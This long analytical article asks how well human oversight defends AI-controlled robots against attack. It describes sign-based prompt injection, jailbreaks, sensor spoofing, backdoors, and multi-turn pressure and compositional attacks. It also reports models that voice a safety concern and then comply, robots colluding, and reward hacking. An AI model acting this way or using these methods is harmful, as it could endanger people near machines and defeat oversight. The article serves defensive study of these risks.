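# Human oversight as a defence against attacks on AI-driven robots: where it helps and where it is doubtful

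## What does it mean to have a person oversee a robot?

Human oversight of a robot means that a person can approve, watch, redirect or stop the machine while a computer chooses its movements. Industrial machines had stop buttons long before modern AI, but oversight has gained a new purpose since engineers began putting AI models in charge of robots, vehicles and drones. Researchers call these machines embodied AI systems when an AI model chooses at least part of what they physically do. Attackers can mislead the model through its instructions, surroundings, sensors or training data, and human oversight is often named as the best defence against some of these attacks. How much a person can do depends on the stage at which they can intervene, so this section begins with how an instruction becomes a movement.

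### From an instruction to a movement

One common design splits the work between a language model, which plans, and a fixed set of skills, which move the robot. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, described an influential version called SayCan. They proposed 551 short skills for a kitchen robot, such as picking up a can or driving to a table, each with a brief description in words. When someone gives the robot an instruction, the language model estimates how likely each skill is to be a useful next step. A separate learned function uses the camera image to estimate how likely the robot is to complete that skill from where it now stands. The system multiplies the two:

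score of a skill = P(useful next step, given the instruction) × P(skill succeeds, given the current state)

The robot runs the skill with the highest score. If no can is in view, "pick up the can" scores low, however sensible it sounds. The system then adds the chosen skill to the plan and scores everything again, until "done" scores highest. On 101 tasks with a real robot, this check against the physical scene nearly doubled performance compared with versions without it. The design also gives an overseer a plan in plain words, one step at a time.

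Later systems use different parts in the same basic loop. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that breaks a goal into steps, a translation stage that turns the steps into program calls or motor commands, hardware that carries them out, and a feedback path that returns the result to the planner. For a robot that mostly drives around, the steps may be places on a route. For example, *LM-Nav*, reviewed in *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), turns an instruction in everyday language into waypoints for a navigation program.

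A vision-language-action model, or VLA, removes most of these stages. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as a probability π(A | o). The observation o consists of the current camera images, the instruction and the robot's readings of its own joints. The output A is a short sequence of movements, called a "chunk". The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, takes a new observation and computes the next chunk. Designers choose how many movements the robot makes between observations. Making fewer allows quicker responses to a changing scene but requires more computing, as *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) explains.

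AI models can produce a robot's movements too quickly for a person to read and approve them. In Kadam and Parsa's collection of published figures, the open model OpenVLA runs about six times a second, and NVIDIA's GR00T N1 computes a chunk of 16 movements in about 64 milliseconds. A person can still approve the instruction, and with some designs a little more. The model π0.5 produces a short subtask in words before its movements, and MolmoAct produces a path that a person can edit. In a VLA without such extras, there may be nothing to inspect between the camera image and the motion. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* that the model may not expose its picture of the world, its reasoning or its plan as separate outputs.

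Readable planners are still relevant because general-purpose models have recently become good enough to direct robots themselves, sometimes by calling a VLA as one of their skills. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Robots*, report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 22.48% of attempts on average across 42 simulated manipulation tasks, against 19.34% for the best trained robot policy in their comparison. Both rates are too low for either system to be dependable. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry in a simulated household contest. The entry uses a learned policy for most tasks and an Astra-based agent for 14 of them. A person may therefore oversee a robot that produces readable steps for one job and only movements for the next.

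### Five forms of oversight

People use "human in the loop" for anything from labelling training data to holding a theoretical right of veto. For a moving machine, a more useful question is when the person acts and what information they have at that moment.

In approval before action, which is the narrow sense of "human in the loop", the machine proposes a step or a whole plan and waits for a person to approve it. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI, gives the example of a pilot who uses an AI system to identify a target and explicitly authorises each stage that follows. The person sees a proposal, perhaps a sentence or a line on a map, and has to imagine what would happen if the machine carried it out.

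A person is on the loop when the machine acts by itself while they watch and can interrupt it. They may watch the robot directly or through video and status messages. European law gives a fairly narrow version of this role. The Machinery Regulation (European Union, 2026) allows the remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine to stop it, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while the supervisor can see, directly or indirectly, its movement and working area. The supervision need not be continuous, so the machine has to send alerts about dangerous situations that call for intervention. The control system must also perform its safety functions by itself, even while the supervisor is giving orders, so the supervisor adds to the automatic safeguards and does not replace them.

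In remote assistance, the machine initiates contact with the person. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines it for automated vehicles as the event-driven provision of information or advice by a remote operator. The definition excludes driving and any immediate safety-critical intervention, so the vehicle keeps control of its movements. The AVSC (2023), an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, describes the usual case, in which a vehicle meets circumstances beyond its design, brings itself to a minimal risk condition (the safest state it can reach alone, such as stopping at the roadside) and may request guidance from a remote operator. The operator sees the scene because the vehicle's software has registered a difficulty. If an attack causes errors that the software does not register as a difficulty, the vehicle may not request help.

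In teleoperation, a person controls the robot's movements directly from a distance. BSI calls the road version remote driving and defines it as performing the driving task in real time, with authority to overrule the automated system's control of the vehicle's motion. An attacker who misleads the AI model achieves much less while a person is steering. But the person still depends on cameras, sensors and a network connection, which an attacker may also reach.

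The emergency stop is the simplest form of oversight, because the person only has to judge that the motion should end, not diagnose what is wrong. They are often standing near the machine and can see directly what is happening. However, if the stop signal passes through software the attacker controls, the attacker can block it. For self-propelled machinery with a driver, the European rules require, where safety demands it, an emergency stopping device with a fully independent control in case the main one fails. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example when a drone is in mid-air or a vehicle is on a level crossing.

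### How attackers mislead the machine

A jailbreak is wording that gets a language model past the limits its makers trained into it. Jailbreaking a chatbot produces forbidden text, but jailbreaking a robot must also produce commands that the hardware can run. Huang and colleagues report that many chatbot jailbreaks fail at this point because the plans contain logical errors or call functions that do not exist. Their survey also describes cases in which a model refuses a harmful request in words but still generates the commands to carry it out. An overseer who followed only the conversation would wrongly conclude that the model had blocked the request.

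Misleading text in the surroundings needs no access to the robot's software or its user's account. Someone puts up a sign, the robot's camera picks it up, and the model treats the words as an instruction. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this at the University of California, Santa Cruz, which publicised the work in January 2026. They used an automated search to choose a sign's wording and appearance, then measured the attack success rate: the share of trials in which the model gave the output the attacker wanted. The best rates reached 95.5% for a drone system that searches for a particular object, 81.8% for a driving system working from road photographs, and 72.8% for a simulated drone choosing where to land. (UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, the university's own summary, gives 68.1% for the landing task.)

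The team then printed the signs and tested them on a small robotic car in a university corridor, with a second car blocking the way. The correct command was to stop. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly gave the command to proceed in about 4% of trials without a sign, about 88% with a sign on the blocking car, and about 92% with a sign beside it. InternVL, an open model, was harder to mislead. Its error rate was 17% without a sign, 54% with a sign on the car, and 42% with a sign beside it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the exact percentages may not hold for newer models. In one example, GPT-4o's written reasoning described the sign, mentioned that the vehicle could collide if it moved forward, and then treated the sign as an indication that moving forward was safe.

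The attack matters for oversight because people could read the signs. A bystander could have seen "PROCEED ONWARD" on the back of a stationary car and thought it odd. Burbano and colleagues recognised that this was a drawback for the attacker, and they got the attack to work in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which fewer people nearby might understand. Their success rates measure how the models responded, so they don't show whether a person would notice the signs.

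Some attacks alter the raw images or sensor signals that a robot receives. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, survey small visual changes that cause a vision system to misread a stop sign, along with spoofing, which feeds a sensor false readings, and jamming, which drowns out the true ones. Liu and colleagues distinguish these attacks from misleading signs, which the vision system reads correctly but the model wrongly treats as authoritative, whereas a tampered signal is already false when it reaches the model. The difference also matters for a human observer, because a person can read a sign but may have no way to perceive a false laser reading, and the scene may look entirely normal.

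Hidden triggers, which researchers call backdoors, are planted even earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data or the model. The model behaves normally until it encounters a particular phrase, object or situation, then does what the attacker intended. An overseer therefore learns little from watching the model behave well for weeks. The trigger may look like an everyday command or a familiar object, so the first visible sign of the attack may be the harmful movement itself.

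Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attack research up to August 2026 and found that they concentrated on perception and on the interfaces through which a model issues actions. They caution that such counts measure researchers' attention, not how often attacks happen in deployment.

### Two harmless orders

Some attacks contain nothing that looks suspicious on its own. Suppose a warehouse uses a movable barrier to keep people on foot out of an aisle where robots drive. A robot receives an order to move the barrier aside so that a cleaner can get in. Later it receives an order to drive fast down the same aisle and collect a pallet. A supervisor would normally have no reason to object to either order. But if the barrier is still aside, the second order sends a heavy machine at speed towards a place where somebody may be working. An attacker might have supplied both orders, or might have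 known about the cleaning and supplied only the second.

Huang and colleagues give a simpler example, the command "move forward", which can be safe in open space and catastrophic near a person. Whether an order is dangerous depends on the state of the world when the robot carries it out, and here the first order has changed that state. A filter that examines each order separately will pass both. The robot's own model may do no better, since most VLAs, according to Kadam and Parsa, work from the current observation and keep no history. If the displaced barrier is out of the camera's view, the model's input contains no record that it moved.

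A person might remember the cleaner. Whether they get the chance depends on the form of oversight.

| Form of oversight | What the person has to go on | Last chance to prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Two separate requests, perhaps hours apart | Before approving the fast drive |
| Watching with a veto | Video or a map of the aisle, if the barrier shows on it | While the robot is gathering speed |
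| Remote assistance | Nothing, unless the robot sends a query | While answering the query |
| Teleoperation | The robot's camera view and the operator's own knowledge of the site | At any point while driving, if the robot can still stop |
| Emergency stop | The aisle itself, for someone standing nearby | While the robot can still stop short of the cleaner |

### Four links between an attack and a stop

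However the person is involved, they prevent the harm only if four things happen in turn. Signs of the attack have to reach them. They have to notice that something is wrong. They have to act while there is still time. And their command has to take effect on the machine. As a probability:

P(attack stopped) = P(signs reach the person) × P(noticed, given that) × P(acted in time, given that) × P(command takes effect, given that)

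Each "given that" refers to everything before it. The third term, for example, is the chance of acting in time among the cases where signs arrived and the person noticed them. The equation is the multiplication rule for a sequence of events, so it does not assume that the events are independent. It covers only what the person contributes. An automatic guardrail, which blocks or changes an unsafe movement, might stop the robot whether or not anyone was watching.

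In the warehouse, the first link fails if the supervisor's screen shows the robot's forward view and the barrier is out of frame. The second fails if the supervisor sees the barrier standing to one side and correctly assumes that this is part of the cleaning. The third fails if the supervisor doesn't respond in time to stop a robot that is already accelerating. The fourth fails if the wireless connection drops, if the attacker has interfered with the stop signal, or if the robot doesn't have enough room left to brake.

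Because the terms multiply, the result can never exceed the smallest of them. Suppose, for illustration, that three links each hold 95% of the time and the person acts in time in only 20% of cases. The whole chain then stops about 17% of attacks. Making the three good links perfect raises that to only 20%, while doubling the person's rate to 40% instead raises it to about 34%. Even with no obvious weak link, a chain of four links at 90% each stops only about 66% of attacks.

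Two of the four links have little to do with the person's skill or care. If the screen shows nothing unusual, or the stop command never arrives, the person has failed only in a formal sense. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), which draws on computer science and law, similarly finds that such arrangements are prone to failures often outside the human's control, and warns against making scapegoats of the people in them. The law review article *Humans in the Loop* (2023) concludes that policymakers should regulate the whole system of person and machine instead of carelessly placing a person inside it.

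The equation also needs separate values for each kind of attack. A legible sign in front of a camera may score well on the first link, while a false sensor reading may score close to zero. Averaging the two would be reasonable for accidents, because nobody chooses which kind happens. If an overseer stops 90% of one kind of attack and 10% of another, and both are equally common, the average is 50%. But an attacker who knows these rates and can carry out either kind will use the second, so the overseer will stop only 10% of attempts.

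## Why is human oversight proposed against attacks on robots?

Researchers propose human oversight mainly against attacks that look harmless to an automatic filter. Perhaps the most explicit proposal comes from Failure-First, a self-published project that studies how AI systems fail. It compares six families of attacks, grouped by mechanism, and names the best defence against each. It chooses human oversight for pressure attacks and for attacks that change the meaning of words. For compositional attacks, which combine harmless steps into a dangerous whole, it recommends either human oversight or an automatic monitor that follows the robot's reasoning over several steps.

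### Six ways to mislead a warehouse robot

The open barrier and the fast drive described earlier make up a compositional attack. Failure-First's *Six New Attack Families*, a blog post that accompanies the comparison, describes a version that splits the orders among several machines. One robot is ordered to move the barrier aside, and another is ordered to drive fast. Neither robot's model receives both orders, but a supervisor who monitors the orders to both robots can, at least in principle, see the whole sequence.

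A pressure attack repeats one unsafe request and changes only the circumstances around it. The project's scripts do this in four turns. An attacker in the warehouse might first ask the robot, in neutral words, to drive down the aisle at full speed while the barrier is aside. On the second turn they add that every other route is blocked. On the third they plead that a colleague will lose her job if the pallet is late, and on the fourth they claim that the site manager has ordered it. Since the request itself stays the same, the project proposes to measure the effect of pressure by subtraction:

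drift = success rate on turn 4 − success rate on turn 1

A positive drift wouldn't measure the effect of pressure alone, because repetition by itself may change a model's answer. A control script that makes the neutral request on all four turns would separate the two effects. The blog post includes no drift figures.

In a meaning-displacement attack, the attacker changes the stated purpose of a movement but not the movement itself. For example, "move the barrier" becomes "open the evacuation route". The comparison also covers attacks that redefine safety terms. Suppose an attacker tells the robot in the morning that an aisle counts as "clear" when there are no pallets in it. In the afternoon, the robot finds no pallets, treats the aisle as clear, and accelerates towards a cleaner in the aisle.

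A filter that examines one message at a time misses the redefinition, much as it would pass the two warehouse orders, because the new meaning arrives in one message and takes effect in another. Pressure attacks are a less obvious case, since the request is unsafe from the first turn and a filter could in theory block it immediately. But "drive down the aisle at full speed" is an ordinary order in a warehouse. To recognise the danger, the filter would have to know that the barrier has been moved aside and that people work there. Failure-First rates input filters as ineffective against all six families, but it reports no results from running one, so the rating is a judgement about how filters work.

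The project recommends other defences against the remaining three families of attack. One of these families is collusion, in which robots that should check each other's routes start approving them without checking, or divide a harmful job into parts that look innocent. Against collusion, it recommends auditing all the machines together, or requiring several of them to agree independently, because each robot's record may look normal on its own.

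The project recommends a fixed rule for conflicts between sensors to defend against sensor spoofing. An attacker might feed the laser scanner false data showing an empty aisle while the camera still shows a cleaner there. The rule could make the robot stop whenever either sensor detects a person. A supervisor watching the video would see the cleaner, but might not know that the robot was relying on the scanner.

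Reward hacking can happen without an attacker. A robot that earns points for each pallet it delivers may learn to skip the slow safety check at the end of the aisle. The project recommends checking the reward function while the robot runs, to catch cases where the points no longer match what the operator wants.

### How strong is the evidence?

| Attack family | Recommended defence | Successful attacks | 95% confidence interval |
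|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional | Human oversight, or monitors of multi-step reasoning | 5 of 8 | 31% to 86% |
| Pressure | Human oversight | 4 of 6 | 30% to 90% |
| Meaning displacement | Human oversight | 5 of 9 | 27% to 81% |
| Collusion between machines | Audit or consensus across machines | No tests | – |
| Sensor spoofing | Fixed rule for conflicts between sensors | No tests | – |
| Reward hacking | Checks on the reward function during operation | No tests | – |

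The intervals overlap too much to rank the three families, as the project acknowledges. A different outcome in one of the six pressure transcripts would have changed the rate from 67% to 50% or 83%. Failure-First still ranks compositional attacks as the most severe, partly because it says they have the highest measured success rate, although its own figure for pressure attacks is higher. The same document also has a smaller error, giving a total of 100 scenarios for families whose listed scenarios add up to 130.

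The 23 usable transcripts came from two models, Mistral Small 24B and Nemotron Super 120B. Both received the scenarios as text, with no robot or simulator attached. A third model, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, graded the transcripts. The project uses an AI grader because it found that keyword matching had overcounted successful attacks about fourfold in earlier work. But neither the comparison nor the post shows how often Haiku agreed with a human grader on these 23 transcripts.

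The most common verdict in all three families was partial compliance, where the models typically mentioned a safety concern and then went ahead. The project must have counted this as a successful attack, because failed attacks were a minority in each family. In a robot, partial compliance could mean anything from driving slowly down the aisle to writing a plan that no controller could run. Liu and colleagues warn in their survey that counting every response without a refusal as a successful physical attack overstates the risk.

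Neither the comparison nor the blog post describes a test with a human overseer. The success rates measure how often attacks on two language models worked without one. They suggest that these models need some further defence, but they don't show whether human oversight would be a good one.

Partial compliance offers one hint in favour of oversight. Elsewhere on its site, Failure-First reports that in 34.2% of compliant responses, the model's written reasoning had already identified the safety problem. A person reading that reasoning as it was produced would have seen the warning. A simple program could also pause the robot whenever such a warning appeared, and it would check every line. Neither would help with a vision-language-action model that produces movements and no text.

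The recommendation comes from a project that calls itself a research lab, but Failure-First's *Adrian Wedd, Principal Researcher* identifies Wedd as the only human in it. The other sixteen "team members" are roles that he gives to sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, including "Rose Tyler", who signs the post on the six families. The agents produce the transcripts, the grading and the reports, while Wedd sets the direction, reviews the findings and takes responsibility for what he publishes. The "expert judgment" behind the severity ranking may therefore be largely a language model's, reviewed by one person.

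The project also sells adversarial testing, safety audits and advice, which gives it a commercial reason to conclude that attacks are alarming. It has less obvious reason to favour human oversight over other defences, and it openly lists the comparison's limitations. The attacks are plausible even without its data. Liu and colleagues independently describe how an attack can pass through several stages of a robot's software when each step looks reasonable on its own but the combination is unsafe.

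### Would pressure work on the overseer too?

The pressure attack resembles telephone fraud. Over four turns, the attacker makes a request, invents a constraint, appeals to sympathy and finally claims authority. Failure-First attributes the attack's strength to "universal conversational dynamics". If those dynamics are universal, they apply to the supervisor as well as the robot.

A supervisor may even be easier to pressure than the robot in some respects, because the person who approves its routes has a job to lose and may have to explain a late delivery. An attacker's message about an impatient site manager could be believable because the manager often is impatient. But the supervisor can ring the manager to check. This works even against a perfectly written message, provided the supervisor takes the time to call and uses a number that didn't come from the attacker.

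How well oversight works depends heavily on what the supervisor sees on screen. A supervisor who sees only the proposed movement can't be swayed by the attacker's pleading, but also misses the strongest sign that someone is manipulating the robot. With meaning displacement, hiding the conversation may not help at all, because the misled model describes its plan in the attacker's terms. "Open the evacuation route in aisle four" sounds responsible, whereas "Move the barrier in aisle four aside; one person is working behind it" gives the supervisor a reason to object. Producing the second description requires software that reports the physical change directly, without relying on the model's stated purpose.

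Failure-First ranks pressure combined with redefinition among the three most dangerous combinations of attacks, although it describes its estimates for combinations as theoretical. These are the two attack families for which it recommends only human oversight. An attacker who combined them would be using the same methods on the person that had already worked on the model. The project's manifesto also argues that evaluations without people miss excessive deference and confusion about who has authority. By that standard, its comparison still lacks the most important experiment, a test of whether people notice the attacks. Such experiments exist in related fields such as driving.

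### What the surveys of 2026 recommend

Support for a human role extends well beyond one small project. TranSpread's *When AI enters the physical world, safety gets real* (2026), a press release, summarises a review by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, University College London and two other institutions. They recommend combining several defences with continuous monitoring and human oversight of critical decisions. They argue mainly that no single filter can protect the whole path from sensor to movement. They also want robots to recognise when they are uncertain and switch to a safe behaviour. This is a recommendation by specialists, not a finding that oversight reduced successful attacks, and it leaves open the difficult question of which decisions are critical. In the warehouse, moving the barrier probably wouldn't count as critical, even though it makes the later drive dangerous.

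The strongest argument for human oversight in the survey by Liu and colleagues comes from a point they make about automatic checkers. A designer may add a second AI model to judge the first one's plans, but if both use the same underlying model, prompt style or representation of the world, an attack that works against one may also work against the other. A human judge doesn't share the model's peculiar weaknesses but may still rely on the same information. If the supervisor's map comes from the same falsified sensor data as the robot's plan, the supervisor can't use it to check the plan independently.

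Besides the lack of a readable plan in some VLAs, several other points in the survey count against human approval. Hidden triggers can make a robot's movements drift gradually instead of producing an obviously dangerous command. Large AI supervisors may be too slow to check every action in a fast control loop, and a person is slower still. Liu and colleagues suggest layers of checks that run at different speeds. Fast geometric checks would enforce hard limits, larger models would examine the meaning of the robot's actions less often, and the system would escalate only when uncertainty or anomalies became high. They don't assign a person to any layer, although a person could presumably receive the escalated cases.

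Few of the defences in the survey involve people. Going by the titles and mechanisms in its table, 3 of the 61 do, or about 5%:

- *Ask Before You Act* uses the model's uncertainty about its own output to decide when a person should intervene. Its developers tested it in simulation.
- *Human-Assisted Robotic Policy Refinement* turns human interventions into preferences between actions, apparently to train the robot.
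- *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling* uses human corrections in a similar way, again apparently for training.

Only *Ask Before You Act* seems to put a person between the model and a dangerous movement while the robot is working, and it consults that person only when the model is unsure. In the sign experiments described earlier, GPT-4o mentioned a possible collision and then confidently decided that it was safe to proceed. If an attack makes the model both wrong and confident, the person is not consulted.

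By comparison, 46 of the 61 defences cover the interface where a model's output becomes an action, and 18 cover the control of movement (some cover both). Liu and colleagues see this as an engineering preference for a last barrier that can still work when earlier ones have failed. The small number of human defences means that the recommendation of human oversight has little direct research behind it. It doesn't show that people defend badly, because AI researchers tend to publish algorithms rather than work on training supervisors or designing stop buttons.

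A similar concern applies to software agents, which act on computers instead of through motors. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026), a review of 85 papers on the security of these agents, describes attacks that change an agent's goals but have no noticeable effect until it has carried out many intermediate steps. An overseer who judges by results would notice such an attack late even on a computer, and a robot may have moved the barrier, delivered three pallets and started down the aisle before anything looks wrong.

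### An overseer who never makes mistakes

Some security analyses include a person and assume that the person is always right. *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019), which predates the current generation of robot models, makes this assumption explicitly. Its defence is meant to protect image classifiers, such as those that read road signs for a driver-assistance system, against small input changes designed to cause a wrong classification.

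The defence gives each car its own classifiers, because an attacker can obtain the one that the factory installs in every car and design stickers to fool it. Each car makes several altered copies of the factory classifier, retrains them and keeps them private. When the camera detects a sign, each copy classifies it. If too few copies agree, the system flags a possible attack. In autonomous mode, it still uses the most common answer. In human-in-the-loop mode, it refers the sign to a person to identify.

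A preliminary measurement shows why disagreement between classifiers is useful. Twenty newly trained classifiers labelled images designed to deceive the original classifier. At least one disagreed with the others on 51% of the images. All 20 agreed on the other 49%, and in 99.5% of those cases the attack failed against all 20.

The benefit of adding a person then depends on four quantities:

- d, the share of attacks that the system detects
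- v, how often the vote is right on detected attacks
- h, how often the person is right on detected attacks
- m, how often the vote is right on undetected attacks

The system defends itself successfully with these probabilities:

Without a person: d × v + (1 − d) × m

With a person: d × h + (1 − d) × m

The difference is d × (h − v), so the person can improve results only on attacks that the system detects, and only by being right more often than the vote would have been. Song and colleagues set h to 1, which means the person is always right. They argue that this is reasonable because an attacker tries to keep the changes too small for people to see, and they note that their analysis could include human error.

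This illustration assumes that the vote is right on 90% of detected attacks and takes the other figures from the measurement. The system then succeeds about 94.7% of the time by itself and about 99.8% with a person who is always right. With a person who is right 80% of the time, it succeeds about 89.6% of the time, which is worse than leaving the person out. Whether human oversight helps or harms therefore depends on the value assumed for h, the person's accuracy.

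The same paper contains a reason to doubt this assumption. The attack's strength is adjustable. At the lowest setting, people can barely see the changes to a handwritten digit. At a middle setting the distortion is clear, and at the highest it can erase the digit. In tests on one set of photographs, stronger distortion also made the attack more effective against a new classifier. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can therefore make a wrong vote more likely and, in extreme cases, leave the person with nothing legible. A person who sees a ruined sign may still slow down without being able to read it, which would be a good response but not the correct classification that the analysis assumes.

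Human oversight also adds work when there is no attack. If the detector flags every image, the person has to classify every sign, including those nobody has tampered with. Song and colleagues count these false alarms as an unnecessary burden. Making the detector more sensitive raises d and sends the person more attacks, but also more harmless signs.

### Should machines defend machines?

A rival proposal is to have other AI systems defend the robots. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, argues that protecting humanoids will require a shift towards "Cybersecurity AI", meaning AI that does the security work and adapts to machines that are both physical and digital. The usual argument for this view is that an attack program can try many things in the time it takes a person to read one alert, so a defence that waits for the person may always be late.

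His evidence comes from taking apart a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, and examining its software. Its encryption relied on fixed keys, so he could decrypt configuration files away from the robot. The robot also kept connections open to outside servers and sent them sound, images, spatial data and the state of its motors, without clear notice to the user or a request for consent. He then ran a Cybersecurity AI agent on the robot to map the manufacturer's cloud systems and prepare an attack on them.

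The G1 demonstration is good evidence for monitoring a robot's network traffic automatically. A G1 that sends recordings to a distant server may walk exactly like one that doesn't, so a person watching it would not notice the difference. The demonstration is much weaker evidence about pressure attacks or the open barrier, where the problem is the robot's next action rather than a suspicious connection. It also included an AI agent preparing an attack, which supports the worry about fast automated attackers but doesn't show how an AI defender compares with a human one.

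Mayoral-Vilches lists his affiliation as Alias Robotics, a robot-security company that could profit if manufacturers decided they needed automated defences. Others can check his technical description of the G1, so this commercial interest matters more when judging his remedy than when judging the faults he found. He also acknowledges that there is little record of real attacks, and quotes an earlier review that reported no known major, publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid.

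The disagreement between the two proposals depends largely on the kind of judgement required. A sensor and a short program can check many times a second whether anything is within a metre of the robot, but checking whether the manager really authorised an action may require a telephone call. An AI defender that has to judge the authorisation from the same messages as the robot's own model could fall for the same claim, as Liu and colleagues warn about AI judges in general. Machines are faster and people can have independent knowledge of the site, but neither advantage is much use alone when stopping an attack requires both.

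### What European law requires

Manufacturers may also provide for human oversight because the law requires it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 14*, requires designers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, organisations that use these systems must also ensure that their overseers have competence, training, authority and support.

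*Article 14 human oversight* requires a design that lets an overseer understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, and interpret its output. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, bring the system to a halt in a safe state, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. These are sensible abilities to have during an attack, but the list is framed around a machine that may be mistaken. It does not specifically cover someone trying to mislead the machine and its overseer together.

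The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed the duties for high-risk systems. Most were to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as biometrics and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I.

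Article 14 will apply only indirectly to most of the robots discussed here. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the Omnibus moved machinery from Section A of the annex to Section B, so the AI Act's technical duties for high-risk systems no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the European Commission must take those duties into account when it writes future rules for particular sectors. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives aviation safety, motor vehicles and machinery as examples of these sectors, so many drones and self-driving cars are treated the same way. The AI Act's 2028 date therefore probably does not apply to a warehouse robot.

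The Machinery Regulation is the more immediate law for that robot and applies from 20 January 2027. Besides the rules on remote supervisors described earlier, it requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could create a hazard, where the circumstances and risks call for it. Article 15 of the AI Act sets a comparable duty, which covers resistance to manipulated inputs and training data. Both duties concern the machine's own resistance to attack, and neither law expressly requires a manufacturer to prove that a human overseer would notice an attack and stop it in time.

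There is no agreed way to prove that human oversight is effective, even when nobody is attacking the robot. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to set standards for when oversight works, when overseers recognise their own automation bias, and when they understand the system well enough. It is easier to check that a stop button exists. A test of the overseer would have to stage realistic attacks without warning during ordinary work and count how many the person stopped.

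## Do people notice when a machine is under attack?

People catch some attacks fairly reliably and miss others almost completely. In the experiments so far, detection depended largely on whether the attack left visible signs and whether people had something to compare them with. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people overseeing a robot run by a vision-language-action model notice an attack. The closest evidence comes from drivers looking at pictures of doctored roads, drone operators checking for false GPS signals, and volunteers judging altered images and animations. Much of this evidence dates from 2019 to 2022, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiments directly.

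Detection rates need careful reading. A supervisor who stopped the robot at every movement would catch every attack, so the share of attacks that people flag means little without the share of normal runs that they also flag. Subtracting one from the other gives a rough score:

net detection = share of attacks flagged − share of normal runs flagged

A score of 100 points is perfect. A score of zero means that people flag attacks no more often than they flag normal behaviour.

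### Dirty patches on the road

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on lane centring, a driver-assistance feature that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. The attacker lays a large patch on the road, like those used to repair cracks, printed with pale marks that look like dirt. The lane lines stay visible, so a person still sees a straight lane, but the car's software detects one that bends. In simulated drives built from real road footage, the attack pushed the car out of its lane in at least 97.5% of 80 scenarios.

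The team then recruited 100 people online, all with driving experience, and asked them to imagine driving with lane centring switched on. The participants saw still frames from the driver's viewpoint at five moments, from 3 seconds to 1 second before the car would leave its lane. For each frame they said whether they would take over to avoid danger. The researchers told them the study was about road surfaces and did not mention attacks. They showed a patch without the dirt pattern as a control, and excluded anyone who wanted to take over on the ordinary road.

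Sato and colleagues use 2.5 seconds as the average driver's reaction time. At that point, fewer than 20% of participants chose to take over even with the most conspicuous pattern. With the two subtler patterns, fewer than 15% did, about the same as for the clean patch, so these patterns prompted almost no extra takeovers while a typical driver would still have had time to react. More people chose to take over as the patch came closer, but the rate stayed below 25% for every pattern even at 1 second, just before the steering would start to go wrong.

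The participants probably saw the patch, which was 5.4 metres wide and at least 24 metres long, but they didn't treat a dirty road surface as a reason to distrust the car. Sato and colleagues suggest that the public doesn't know such a patch can be dangerous. Training might help, although drivers who had learned to distrust marks on the road might also take over from the car at many harmless road repairs.

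The researchers also use the 1-second frame, in which the patch is about 7 metres away, to estimate whether a pedestrian would find it suspicious. This is weaker evidence, because the participants were deciding whether to take control of a car. A pedestrian might report a strange patch without thinking it dangerous to drive over.

People reacted very differently to an object that looked out of place. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed 30 people a picture of a large, conspicuous patch on the back of a truck, used in an earlier attack, and 80% said they would take control. The road patch is also large and plainly visible, but dirty repairs are common on roads, while strange printed patterns are rare on trucks.

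### Changes too small to see

Zhou and colleagues designed an attack in which malicious software alters the camera image inside the car before it reaches the cruise-control model, leaving nothing on the road. The model then overestimates the distance to the vehicle in front, and the car accelerates towards it. The alterations can be tiny because the software recalculates them as the scene changes.

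The same 30 people sat in the driver's seat of a parked car and watched motorway videos on the driver-assistance monitor. After each video, they said whether they had noticed anything abnormal that would make them take control. They then answered the same question about an enlarged still from the video. For the two least visible versions of the attack, nobody said they would take over after the video, and fewer than 20% did after the still. Random noise in the image was much more obvious, and over 75% said they would take over, both after the video and after the still.

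The 80% for the truck patch also came from a still image, so it should be compared with the figure below 20% rather than with zero. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often people would have taken over during an unaltered video. That missing figure hardly matters for the two least visible versions, because nobody flagged the attack and so net detection can't have been above zero.

The false image exists only inside the car's computer and on its monitor, so a driver on a real road could still see the real vehicle getting closer through the windscreen. The experiment couldn't test whether people would notice this, because the car was parked. A third of participants said they would look at the monitor for most of a drive, and during an attack they would be looking at the altered picture.

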